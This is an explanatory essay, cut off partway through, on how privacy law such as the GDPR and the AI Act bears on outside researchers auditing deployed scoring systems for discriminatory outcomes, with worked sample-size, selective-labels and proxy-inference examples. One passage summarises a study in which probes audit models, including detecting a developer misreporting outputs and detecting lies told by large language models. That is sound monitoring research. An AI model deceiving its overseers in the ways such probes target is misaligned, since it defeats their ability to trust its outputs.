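# Reconciling privacy law with outside access to outcome data from deployed AI

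## What outside researchers need to see and what privacy law protects

Banks, employers, hospitals, public agencies and online platforms use automated systems to score and rank people and to decide what to offer them. Outside researchers are academics, journalists and civil-society analysts who do not work for a system's operator, the company or public body that runs it. They try to find out whether such systems treat some groups worse than others. For that they usually need records about real people, often including sex, age, ethnic origin or health. Privacy law restricts who may hold such records and who may pass them on.

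An Austrian dispute over a phone contract illustrates the records involved. A phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, identified in the case only as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave CK information that pointed to very good credit standing, which did not fit with the refusal, and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally. The Austrian court hearing her case appointed an expert to the case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, lists what the expert said CK would need. Most of it concerned CK herself: her data (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted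 the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, because CK could not otherwise check that the explanation was true.

CK was asking about her own refusal, but an outsider might want to know whether the same system refuses women more often than men. The outsider can't learn that from CK's file or the formula. They need something like the expert's list with more columns, showing each person's score, the decision that followed, the person's sex, and whether those who got a contract paid their bills. Such records are outcome data, meaning records of what a deployed system decided, scored or showed for real people and, where available, what happened to them afterwards. A disparate outcome is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whether or not it is unlawful or intended.

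### Measuring a disparate outcome

The simplest measure compares selection rates. For a group $a$, the selection rate is

$$s_a = \frac{\text{people in group } a \text{ whom the system approved}}{\text{people in group } a \text{ whom the system assessed}}$$

and researchers report either the difference, $s_a - s_b$, or the ratio, $s_a / s_b$. If a system assesses 1,000 women and 1,000 men and approves 600 of the women and 800 of the men, the difference is −0.20 and the ratio is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a rough warning sign. The ratio needs some care, because it depends on which decision one counts. With approval rates of 96% and 98% the ratio of approvals is a reassuring 0.98, yet the first group gets refusals at twice the rate of the second.

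A gap in selection rates might reflect a real difference in how many people in each group would have paid. The other basic measure therefore compares mistakes. One such error rate is the share of good payers whom the system wrongly refused:

$$m_a = \frac{\text{people in group } a \text{ who would have paid but whom the system refused}}{\text{people in group } a \text{ who would have paid}}$$

The disparity is $m_a - m_b$. In the example, suppose 700 of the women and 850 of the men would have paid, and the system refused 140 of those women and 85 of those men. The error rates are 0.20 and 0.10, so women who would have paid were twice as likely to be refused as men who would have paid. But nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have paid, so researchers studying lending have to make assumptions about the people the lender turned away. Error rates are easier to compute where the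 later event happens regardless of the decision, as when a hospital scores patients for risk and some of them fall ill.

Neither number is enough to determine whether anyone broke the law. In US employment cases, an employer can defend a practice that produces a statistical gap by showing that it serves a business need. Even then, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet the need without significantly affecting the group. In the leading case about AI screening, Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant sued a maker of personnel software. As HR Dive reported, a federal court gave preliminary approval in 2025 to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, while Workday argues that the age discrimination statute doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

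### Why invented applicants are not enough

Researchers without records often test a system from outside by submitting pairs of made-up applications that differ only in one trait, such as sex or age, and comparing the results. This isolates the effect of a single input, which is sometimes enough. In Finland, a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to a tribunal. The scoring method used age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ruled in March 2018. It found direct multiple discrimination and ordered a conditional fine of €100,000, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. Nobody had to count the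 other men the lender had refused, because the scoring method itself awarded points by sex and language.

A rule might ignore sex but give points for full-time work. Invented pairs of applicants who differ only in sex would get identical scores, so the test would detect no difference. But if 80% of the men who really apply work full time and only 50% of the women do, approval rates will still differ, by an amount that depends on who applies. Researchers can't measure that gap with invented applicants. They also can't calculate error rates, because invented applicants never repay or default. Invented applicants may also lack the credit or browsing history that a real decision would depend on.

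In CK's case, the Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. That explanation may well help CK contest her refusal, but it has the same limit, because it contains no figures on anyone else.

### What the GDPR regulates

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A row containing a score, a decision and a postcode can be personal data even without a name. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the "controller" and has most of the legal duties. For outcome data, the controller is normally the operator.

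The GDPR's purpose limitation principle bears directly on audits. It requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. As the law firm Matheson explains, the GDPR presumes that reuse for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so the controller can skip the usual compatibility test. The controller still needs a separate legal basis for the processing.

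Data minimisation allows controllers to hold only the data their purpose requires, which makes testing for bias harder. A lender rarely needs to know an applicant's ethnic origin to make a loan, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies which follow the principle largely prefer not to collect or keep such data.

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and research that EU or national law provides for, with safeguards. Sex and age are not special categories, so a study of refusals by sex faces lighter rules than a study of the same refusals by ethnic origin.

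### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so operators and researchers both have reason to want it. But deleting names does not make data anonymous. The classic demonstration dates from the 1990s, when the Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records that omitted names and addresses but included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same facts beside each voter's name. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six voters shared his birth date, three of those were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital record. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later objected that many Cambridge residents were not on the roll, so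 the match alone could not rule out an unregistered man with the same details. He is right that such matches can be uncertain, but news reports can help confirm them, as reports of Weld's collapse at a public event did.

Working out whom a record describes in this way is called re-identification. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, that re-identification tends to succeed against record-level data with many columns and fine-grained values. Unfortunately, auditors need the same kind of data. To see whether a lender refuses older women in rural districts more often, and whether that changed after a software update, an auditor needs age, sex, place and date together. The draft sets out three criteria for anonymity, which are that nobody can isolate one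 person's record, link it with other data about that person, or infer facts about the person from it. Data that meets all three counts as anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The data containing Weld's record failed the first two, because Sweeney isolated his record and linked it to the voter roll.

Pseudonymised data falls between named and anonymous records because codes replace the names but someone keeps the key. In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether such data is still personal data for a recipient without the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back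 to people, according to datenschutz notizen. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, agreed with them. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice held, by its own summary in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection, and for that duty, whether the data is personal is judged from the controller's perspective. The SRB could identify its commenters, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify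 them. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, and the EDPB's draft applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

The ruling helps outside researchers if they act independently of the operator. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends an independent institute excerpts from patient records that do not in themselves identify anyone. Because the institute decides for itself what to do with the records, whether they are personal data is judged from the institute's position. If an analyst works on the operator's behalf and the operator can identify the people, the records are personal data for the analyst too. The hospital still handles personal data when it prepares and sends the file, and an operator whose privacy notice never mentioned researchers may have a real difficulty. The ruling also does not help a researcher who needs surnames and addresses to estimate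 ethnic origin, since those identify people directly.

The GDPR's wording may soon change. A September 2026 draft of amendments would state that pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026). The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

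### What a refusal "for privacy reasons" can mean

An operator that turns a researcher down may cite privacy in quite different situations, and it matters a great deal which one applies.

The law may forbid the transfer of data to researchers even when the operator is willing. Under the GDPR, an operator may not share records of people's health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, and some US federal and state rules bar companies from collecting such data. The researcher then has to ask for less data, find an exception or wait for the law to change.

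The law may instead permit sharing without requiring it. The presumption in favour of research removes one obstacle for operators that want to cooperate, but it doesn't oblige any operator to share data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, likewise lets hospitals share certain records for research without compelling them to. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is unusual in requiring the largest platforms to give data to approved researchers. Elsewhere, an operator that blames the GDPR for withholding records it could lawfully share is choosing to withhold them, and others can try to persuade it to share.

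A contract with a software supplier or a claim to a trade secret may also block access, even when the privacy of the people in the records is not at issue. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret against CK. Austrian law as a rule denied people access to their data where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. CK could rely on this because the data was about her. A researcher has no such right of access, but can point out that EU law does not let a company decide for itself whether its claim of secrecy is valid.

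### Whether minimisation protects people or hides discrimination

Even where the law is clear, people who care about the same minorities disagree about whether anyone should hold the data an audit needs.

One view is that data minimisation protects the groups with most to lose, because nobody can leak, subpoena or repurpose a record that does not exist. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson have documented how US Census Bureau tables of where Japanese Americans lived, which contained no names, helped the Army to round them up in 1942. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *PAI Partner Roundtable* lists more everyday harms of collection, including expanding surveillance infrastructure and assigning people to the wrong group. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and dispute the premise that smart enough methods and sufficient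 data will overcome discrimination. If they are right, the people in the records bear a definite risk for a benefit they may never receive.

The opposing view is that minimisation hides discrimination against those very groups. A company with no record of ethnic origin cannot discover that its system turns down one ethnic group more often, and an outsider will struggle to prove it. Interviews with 38 practitioners for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) found that people whose job was to detect bias often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed. Some had no access to personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data for discrimination assessments. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, describe the US federal government's practice since the 1970s as a large-scale experiment in data minimisation. The two camps overlap,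 since Andrus and Villeneuve wrote their critique at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that later published *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (2025) on how to collect such data with the participation of the people concerned.

A third camp thinks the conflict is mostly avoidable because the law already allows for research. Its members can cite the presumption of compatibility, the exception for research on special category data and now EDPS v SRB. In a factsheet on its draft research guidelines, the EDPB (2026) lists marks of genuine research, such as a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiability and independence. A university study of lending decisions should meet these without much trouble, though a newspaper investigation may fit them less easily. Technical work also supports this camp's view. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), for example, deals with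 monitoring deployed hiring systems through multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

This last position seems right about what the law prohibits for records that already exist. It helps less when the operator simply prefers not to share, and not at all when nobody recorded which group people belong to. In CK's case, the expert expected Dun & Bradstreet to hold each person's sex, so minimisation would not have stopped a comparison of women's and men's scores. The company objected on grounds of trade secrecy instead. It might not have held data on ethnic origin, in which case someone would have had to create that data before comparing scores by ethnic origin. The real disagreement between defenders and critics of minimisation is about creating such data.

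## Deciding which records to ask for and how many

Suppose a lender decides 20,000 loan applications in a year, 18,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from group B. Some group B applicants complain that the lender rejects them more often than group A applicants, and an outside researcher wants to check whether they are right. Assume this lender, unlike many, recorded each applicant's group. The researcher would do better to work out which comparison would settle the complaint and request only the data needed for it, because the lender would have good legal grounds to refuse a request for everything it holds on its applicants.

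### From a suspicion to a request

A single loan application can involve several decisions, such as a score, an automatic cutoff, an override by a loan officer and an interest rate. The complaint is about refusals, so the researcher can leave out the interest rate. But if officers sometimes override the score, the request should cover both the score and the final decision, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or the staff produced the gap.

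The population is everyone the system assessed, including the people it refused. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) recommend defining the population before calculating anything, for example as the loan applicants in a lender's area of operation. If the researcher can get records from only one branch, the conclusions apply only to that branch.

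The records must cover a period long enough to include enough people, but ideally short enough that the system stayed the same. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2007), written for examiners of US savings banks, based sample sizes on the preceding twelve months of lending. If a lender changed its cutoff in June, a full year of records covers two systems, so the researcher needs to know the month of each decision. The exact day is rarely necessary and makes it easier to re-identify people.

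The FDIC's *Fair Lending*, part of a US bank regulator's examination manual, has a useful checklist for choosing fields. One item on it is whether the data will "reflect the data on which decisions were based", which here means income as the lender recorded it at the time, even if it was wrong. For automated scoring, examiners also obtain the variables scored, the cutoffs, any changes to them and the number of overrides. A reasonable request to the lender might cover group, decision, month, loan type, score, software version, override, income band and debt band. It doesn't need to include names, account numbers or dates of birth.

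The request should include repayment data only if the researcher wants to measure errors. Including it also changes the period the request should cover. If the outcome is default within two years, every loan in the study must be at least two years old.

### How a precise request meets the legal tests

EU privacy law also demands most of this narrowing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, call on researchers to determine, when drafting the research plan, which data are strictly necessary. Researchers should use anonymous data if they can. If they can't, for example because they need to follow the same people over time, they should use pseudonymised data. They may use directly identifying data only if strictly necessary and proportionate. So the researcher should ask the lender for counts if counts will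 do, and for pseudonymised rows if the study has to link decisions to later repayments.

A field is necessary if the researcher could not answer the question without it, but requesting it is proportionate only if the answer justifies the intrusion. In a quick guide for EU legislators, the EDPS (2020) breaks proportionality down into what types of data are involved, for how long, and whether they would allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. One suggested remedy for a disproportionate measure is to reduce its scope.

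A 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice shows why an operator may hesitate over a vague request. Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls* reports that the Latvian tax authority had asked a car-sales portal for information about every passenger car advert placed between 14 July and 31 August 2018. The Court held that the GDPR does not in principle rule out such requests. But eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* reports that the data must be necessary for a specific purpose and the period no longer than strictly necessary. The law firm Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities?* (2022) warns that a company that hands over data without checking this risks breaching its own duties. The case was about tax, but the EDPB's research guidelines cite it for the same point.

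The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires researchers who want non-public data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly EU users, to describe the data's format, scope and, where possible, specific attributes, and to justify its necessity and proportionality. The Irish regulator's guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), applies the same test to the time frames. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls the result a data standoff, in which researchers must indicate the data they want even though it may be hard to define. With any operator, researchers can sensibly start by asking for the data dictionary, the list of columns and their definitions, which contains no personal data.

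### How many people the comparison needs

The lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, a gap of 6 points. Some gap would appear by chance even if the system treated the groups alike. Its typical size is the standard error of the difference:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{18{,}000} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0117$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.3 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 3.7 and 8.3 points. The researcher has every application from that year but treats the year as a sample of how the system handles such applicants. About 90% of the variance comes from the smaller group, so another 10,000 records from group A would leave the margin at 2.3 points.

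The researcher has to choose a sample size before seeing any of this. Singh and colleagues give a general formula, which for two groups of equal size comes to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

people in each group, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the approval rates the researcher expects. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With unrounded values the squared term is 7.85. For 60% against 54%,

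$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2400 + 0.2484)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}065$$

and for 60% against 58%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2400 + 0.2436)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}490.$$

A gap one third the size takes about nine times as many people, because the formula squares it.

The lender has nine applicants from group A for every one from group B, so detecting the 6-point gap with a random sample takes about 6,000 applications, some 600 of them from group B. Sampling the groups equally takes only 2,130 applications, but 1,065 of them come from group B, more than half of everyone in that group who applied. Equal sampling uses fewer records overall but exposes more of the minority group, so I would not treat either design as automatically more private.

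A full year of records, covering all 20,000 applications, would give only about a 40% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 53,000 applications, or more than two and a half years of lending. Three years of records would therefore be easy to justify if the suspected gap were 2 points, but excessive if it were 6.

Comparing error rates usually requires more records than comparing selection rates, because only some applicants count towards an error rate. Singh and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts income from US census survey data. Comparing the share of actual positives that the model caught in each group required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

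### When counts are enough and when researchers need rows

Calculating the approval gap and its margin of error requires only four numbers, the approvals and refusals in each of the two groups. The lender can supply these totals without releasing anyone's record, and adding a little noise to protect privacy will barely change totals this large.

Counts can also handle a simple control. Suppose the lender offers small and large loans, and large ones are harder to get:

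| | Small loans approved | Large loans approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,450 of 13,500 (70%) | 1,350 of 4,500 (30%) | 10,800 of 18,000 (60%) |
| Group B | 840 of 1,200 (70%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) |

Within each type of loan, the approval rates are identical. The whole gap arises because group B applies for large loans more often. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect influence of a protected attribute. A raw gap cannot separate the two.

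But a control can also hide discrimination. If staff steered group B applicants towards the harder loans, comparing people within each loan type would remove the effect of that steering from the results. The FDIC checklist includes a question about this kind of steering: whether lenders tell staff not to refer people to costlier products on a prohibited basis.

With more controls, counts become impractical. Five income bands, five debt bands, four grades of credit history and three loan types make 300 combinations, so group B would average fewer than seven people in each. A table that fine reveals almost as much about individuals as the rows would, and is harder to analyse. With coded rows, the researcher can fit a statistical model that accounts for all the factors together.

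Intersecting groups, such as older women in group B, raise a similar problem. With rows, the researcher can widen an age band or combine years until a group is large enough, but a group that remains tiny won't be informative. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many refusals it takes to establish a disparity. Where a system refuses 40% of people overall, roughly this lender's rate, a group of ten needs eight refusals. A simple binomial calculation gives the same result, since chance alone would produce seven or more refusals about 5.5% of the time and eight or more about 1.2%. In a group of three, three refusals wouldn't establish a disparity, because chance alone would produce them 6.4% of the time.

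Rows also expose mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 920 group B applicants whom the lender counted as refused had withdrawn, and nobody in group A had. The lender then approved 1,080 of the 1,800 group B applications it decided, which is 60%, and the gap disappears. This error would be visible in a status column but not in the four totals.

### Repayment is known only for people who got a loan

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the lender wrongly refuses a larger share of good payers in group B than in group A. Say 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid, which is 9,720 people in group A and 972 in group B. Nobody knows how many of the 7,200 refused applicants in group A and the 920 in group B would have repaid. If none of those in group B would have, the lender wrongly refused no good payers there, and if all of them would have, it wrongly refused 920 of 1,892, or 49%. For group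 A the range is 0% to 43%. The records therefore don't show which group fares worse, and the gap could be large in either direction.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine whose outcomes, or labels, anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found the problem in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

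Some analysts treat approved borrowers as if they represented all applicants. Lenders often use "reject inference" instead. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this as filling in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the people who got loans. That works if refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. But if the lender refuses everybody below a certain score, there are no similar borrowers to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records contain every relevant factor.

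Their alternative relies on agreement between experts. If several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the analyst assumes that the outcome would have been bad. This seems risky for a discrimination audit, since decision-makers who share a prejudice will also agree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences in leniency. If applicants reach loan officers more or less at random, a lenient officer approves some people whom a strict one would have refused, and their repayments give evidence about borderline applicants. A researcher who hopes to use this method should ask for a coded officer identifier. They should also ask for the dates of any cutoff changes, since those changes can provide similar evidence.

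The recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of what matters. Courts observe re-arrests rather than crimes, and a health system may record spending rather than illness. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) considers this problem alongside selective labels.

### Whether access to the model can replace records

An operator might offer access to its model in place of more data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much each helps an auditor. In their framework, they choose a quantity to measure and a way to score the auditor's accuracy. A small neural network, called the probe, stands in for the auditor and estimates that quantity from the information available to it about a target model. For each combination of resources, the researchers train probes of several designs and keep the best score. They then draw lines through the combinations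 that perform equally well. If little access with plenty of data lies on the same line as plenty of access with little data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, trained on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps between two groups. Each classifier took five inputs, including group membership. The probe was trained on 1,155 classifiers, validated on 242 and tested on how well it estimated the gap in the other 253. It could send 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries. Its parameter count, between 500 and 200,000, served as the measure of computing power. Access ranged from the yes-or-no prediction alone, through the raw score, to the intermediate values in all three of the classifier's hidden layers.

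Data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe cut the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. With moderately large probes, more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

The results were different in a second task, which used 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a probe could catch a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. A probe given only predictions did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100, but a bigger probe rarely helped. Access also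 helped in a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, though nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

The fairness result comes from tiny models and clean data, and Goyal and colleagues caution that their curves do not represent all audits. The probe always had each person's group, no records were missing, and it measured selection rates rather than errors. It was also trained on over a thousand models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no outside researcher can do that with a lender. The "data" were queries to a model rather than records of real applicants. With 100 queries split equally between two groups, comparing approval rates at the lender would leave a margin of error of about 19 points, so a researcher looking for a 6-point gap should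 take the number of records from the sample-size formula rather than from this experiment.

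## Working out group membership when it was never recorded

The lender in the last example had recorded which of its 20,000 applicants belonged to group B. Many real lenders could supply every other column the researcher asked for, but not that one. They usually know an applicant's age and often their sex, but they have no record of ethnic origin. Someone has to supply that information before anyone can calculate a gap between groups.

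### Why the column is missing

In the EU, the main reason group membership goes unrecorded is that Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data. Consent is an awkward exception for a lender to rely on, because it must be freely given and a person who wants a loan may feel unable to refuse.

US credit law also limits the collection of demographic data. Gupta and colleagues recount that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 tackled discriminatory lending by severely restricting lenders' power to ask about protected characteristics. That restriction makes more sense for prejudiced loan officers than for scoring software, which can produce a gap between groups without any record of who belongs to them. A 2008 report by Congress's audit office concluded that the restriction made it harder to identify lenders that discriminate. Mortgages are the big exception, since a separate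 statute requires lenders to collect applicants' demographic data.

Congress passed the US Privacy Act of 1974 after Watergate to prevent a central government database on citizens. Under the Act, a federal agency may collect only information relevant and necessary to its purpose, and it generally may not pass identifiable records to another agency without the person's written consent. The exceptions cover statistical research, staff who need the records for their work, and "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, but none mentions checking for bias. Under the later Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must seek public comment and White House approval to add a question to a form.

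### What happened when US agencies tried to look

In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. Gupta and colleagues read all 25 action plans that agencies filed in response and found that 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle. Far fewer had a remedy: eight committed to changing their forms, four proposed linking records, two planned surveys and one was estimating race statistically, while 13 offered partial or generic descriptions at most. An agency that would rather not know whether it serves groups equally has a motive to blame missing data, so the 21 plans are weak evidence by themselves that missing data was the real obstacle.

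None of the ten large agencies that Gupta and colleagues examined systematically collected demographic data linked to how its programmes performed. At four of them, the law was an obstacle for some or all programmes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had demographic data only on people who received disaster grants, so nobody could compare them with rejected applicants. The Department of Agriculture banned its staff in 2011 from guessing farmers' race by looking at them, but its software still required an entry for race as late as 2019. In one subsidy programme, more than two thirds of the race records were still employees' guesses.

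Besides legal obstacles, the study found old and incompatible computer systems, a lack of money and staff, and a fear that the question would put people off. Tax experts agreed that asking about race on the main income tax form might deter some people from filing. The remaining obstacle was resistance from agencies or companies that would have to collect the data, in some cases because finding bias carried political or legal risk. When regulators proposed collecting pay data from employers to detect wage discrimination, employers objected on privacy grounds. The White House budget office approved the plan in 2016, halted it in 2017 partly for privacy reasons, and had to resume it in 2019 after a judge found the halt arbitrary.

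Gupta and colleagues recommend that Congress add an exception to the Privacy Act so that agencies can link their records to assess bias. They would let only a separate office see the linked data, not the staff who decide claims. They also want Congress to fund shared secure facilities for this work and shorten the approval process for demographic questions. Agencies should explain on the form how they will use the answers, they argue. These proposals would mainly help the government audit itself, though outsiders would benefit if the shared facilities admitted academics.

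### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

The EU's AI Act contains a permission written for this problem. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring and hiring tools, process special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) counts the rules on bias detection among the key changes. The Parliament and the Council adopted the final text on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text. A new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5).

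Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process special category data, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must still comply with the GDPR, and it must meet six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
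3. Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records state why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not achieve the objective.

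The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias they are looking for must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A lender can therefore rely on Article 4a whether it built or bought its scoring software. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services. It also describes bias detection as a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to one of the GDPR's exceptions.

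An outside researcher cannot use this permission, because it covers only providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is one that uses a system under its own authority. A sociologist studying a lender's software is neither. The fourth condition also stops the lender from handing over ethnic data that it processes under the permission, and the fifth means that the data may no longer exist by the time an outsider wants to check the lender's result.

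A researcher who wants to process ethnic data must rely on the GDPR's exceptions instead, usually the ones for consent or research. Article 4a is still useful in negotiation because a lender can no longer say that EU law gives it no way to test for ethnic bias. The ban on sharing covers the special category data itself, so the lender should be free to publish the approval rates it calculates. But the article expressly creates no duty to run the test for anyone other than the original provider of a high-risk system.

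### Asking people or linking records

The most direct way to learn people's group membership is to ask them. Most researchers treat self-reported ethnicity as the best available ground truth, and people can see what they are being asked and decline. Unfortunately, most do. LinkedIn has invited its US members to state their race or ethnicity, and about 6% have done so, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Fewer than a third of the farmers in the subsidy programme mentioned above reported theirs.

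If a random 6% of the lender's applicants answered, the researcher would have about 1,080 people from group A and 120 from group B. The margin of error on the approval gap would be about 9 points, too wide to detect a 6-point gap. People also don't answer at random, and those who distrust the lender, perhaps because it refused them, may be the least likely to reply. LinkedIn's staff tried to correct for this statistically. Their estimates got the direction of the bias right, but its size was hard to calibrate.

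A survey of a random sample is better because it lets the researcher choose categories that fit the question and contact extra people from small groups. But it costs much more, and the lender would probably have to send the invitations, because a researcher with pseudonymised records has no addresses.

Researchers can link outcome records to a dataset that already contains group membership. The US Social Security Administration no longer asks people their race. It instead works with the Census Bureau to match its records to four population surveys, which covers a large population without new questions. Gupta and colleagues judge that sharing records between agencies has the fewest methodological problems of the available approaches, but it faces legal obstacles. Treasury officials say that confidentiality laws prevent the tax service from acquiring census demographics for systematic use,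 and even one-off research agreements require long legal reviews. Linking also requires names or other identifiers in both datasets, so a researcher usually needs a trusted body to do the matching and return coded rows.

### Estimating ethnicity from surname and address

When nobody will answer and no dataset will link, researchers in the US mostly turn to proxy inference, which means estimating a person's group from other facts. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care, and others have since applied it to lending, advertising and electoral districts. It combines two public census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group living in each area. For a person with a given surname living in a given place,

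$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

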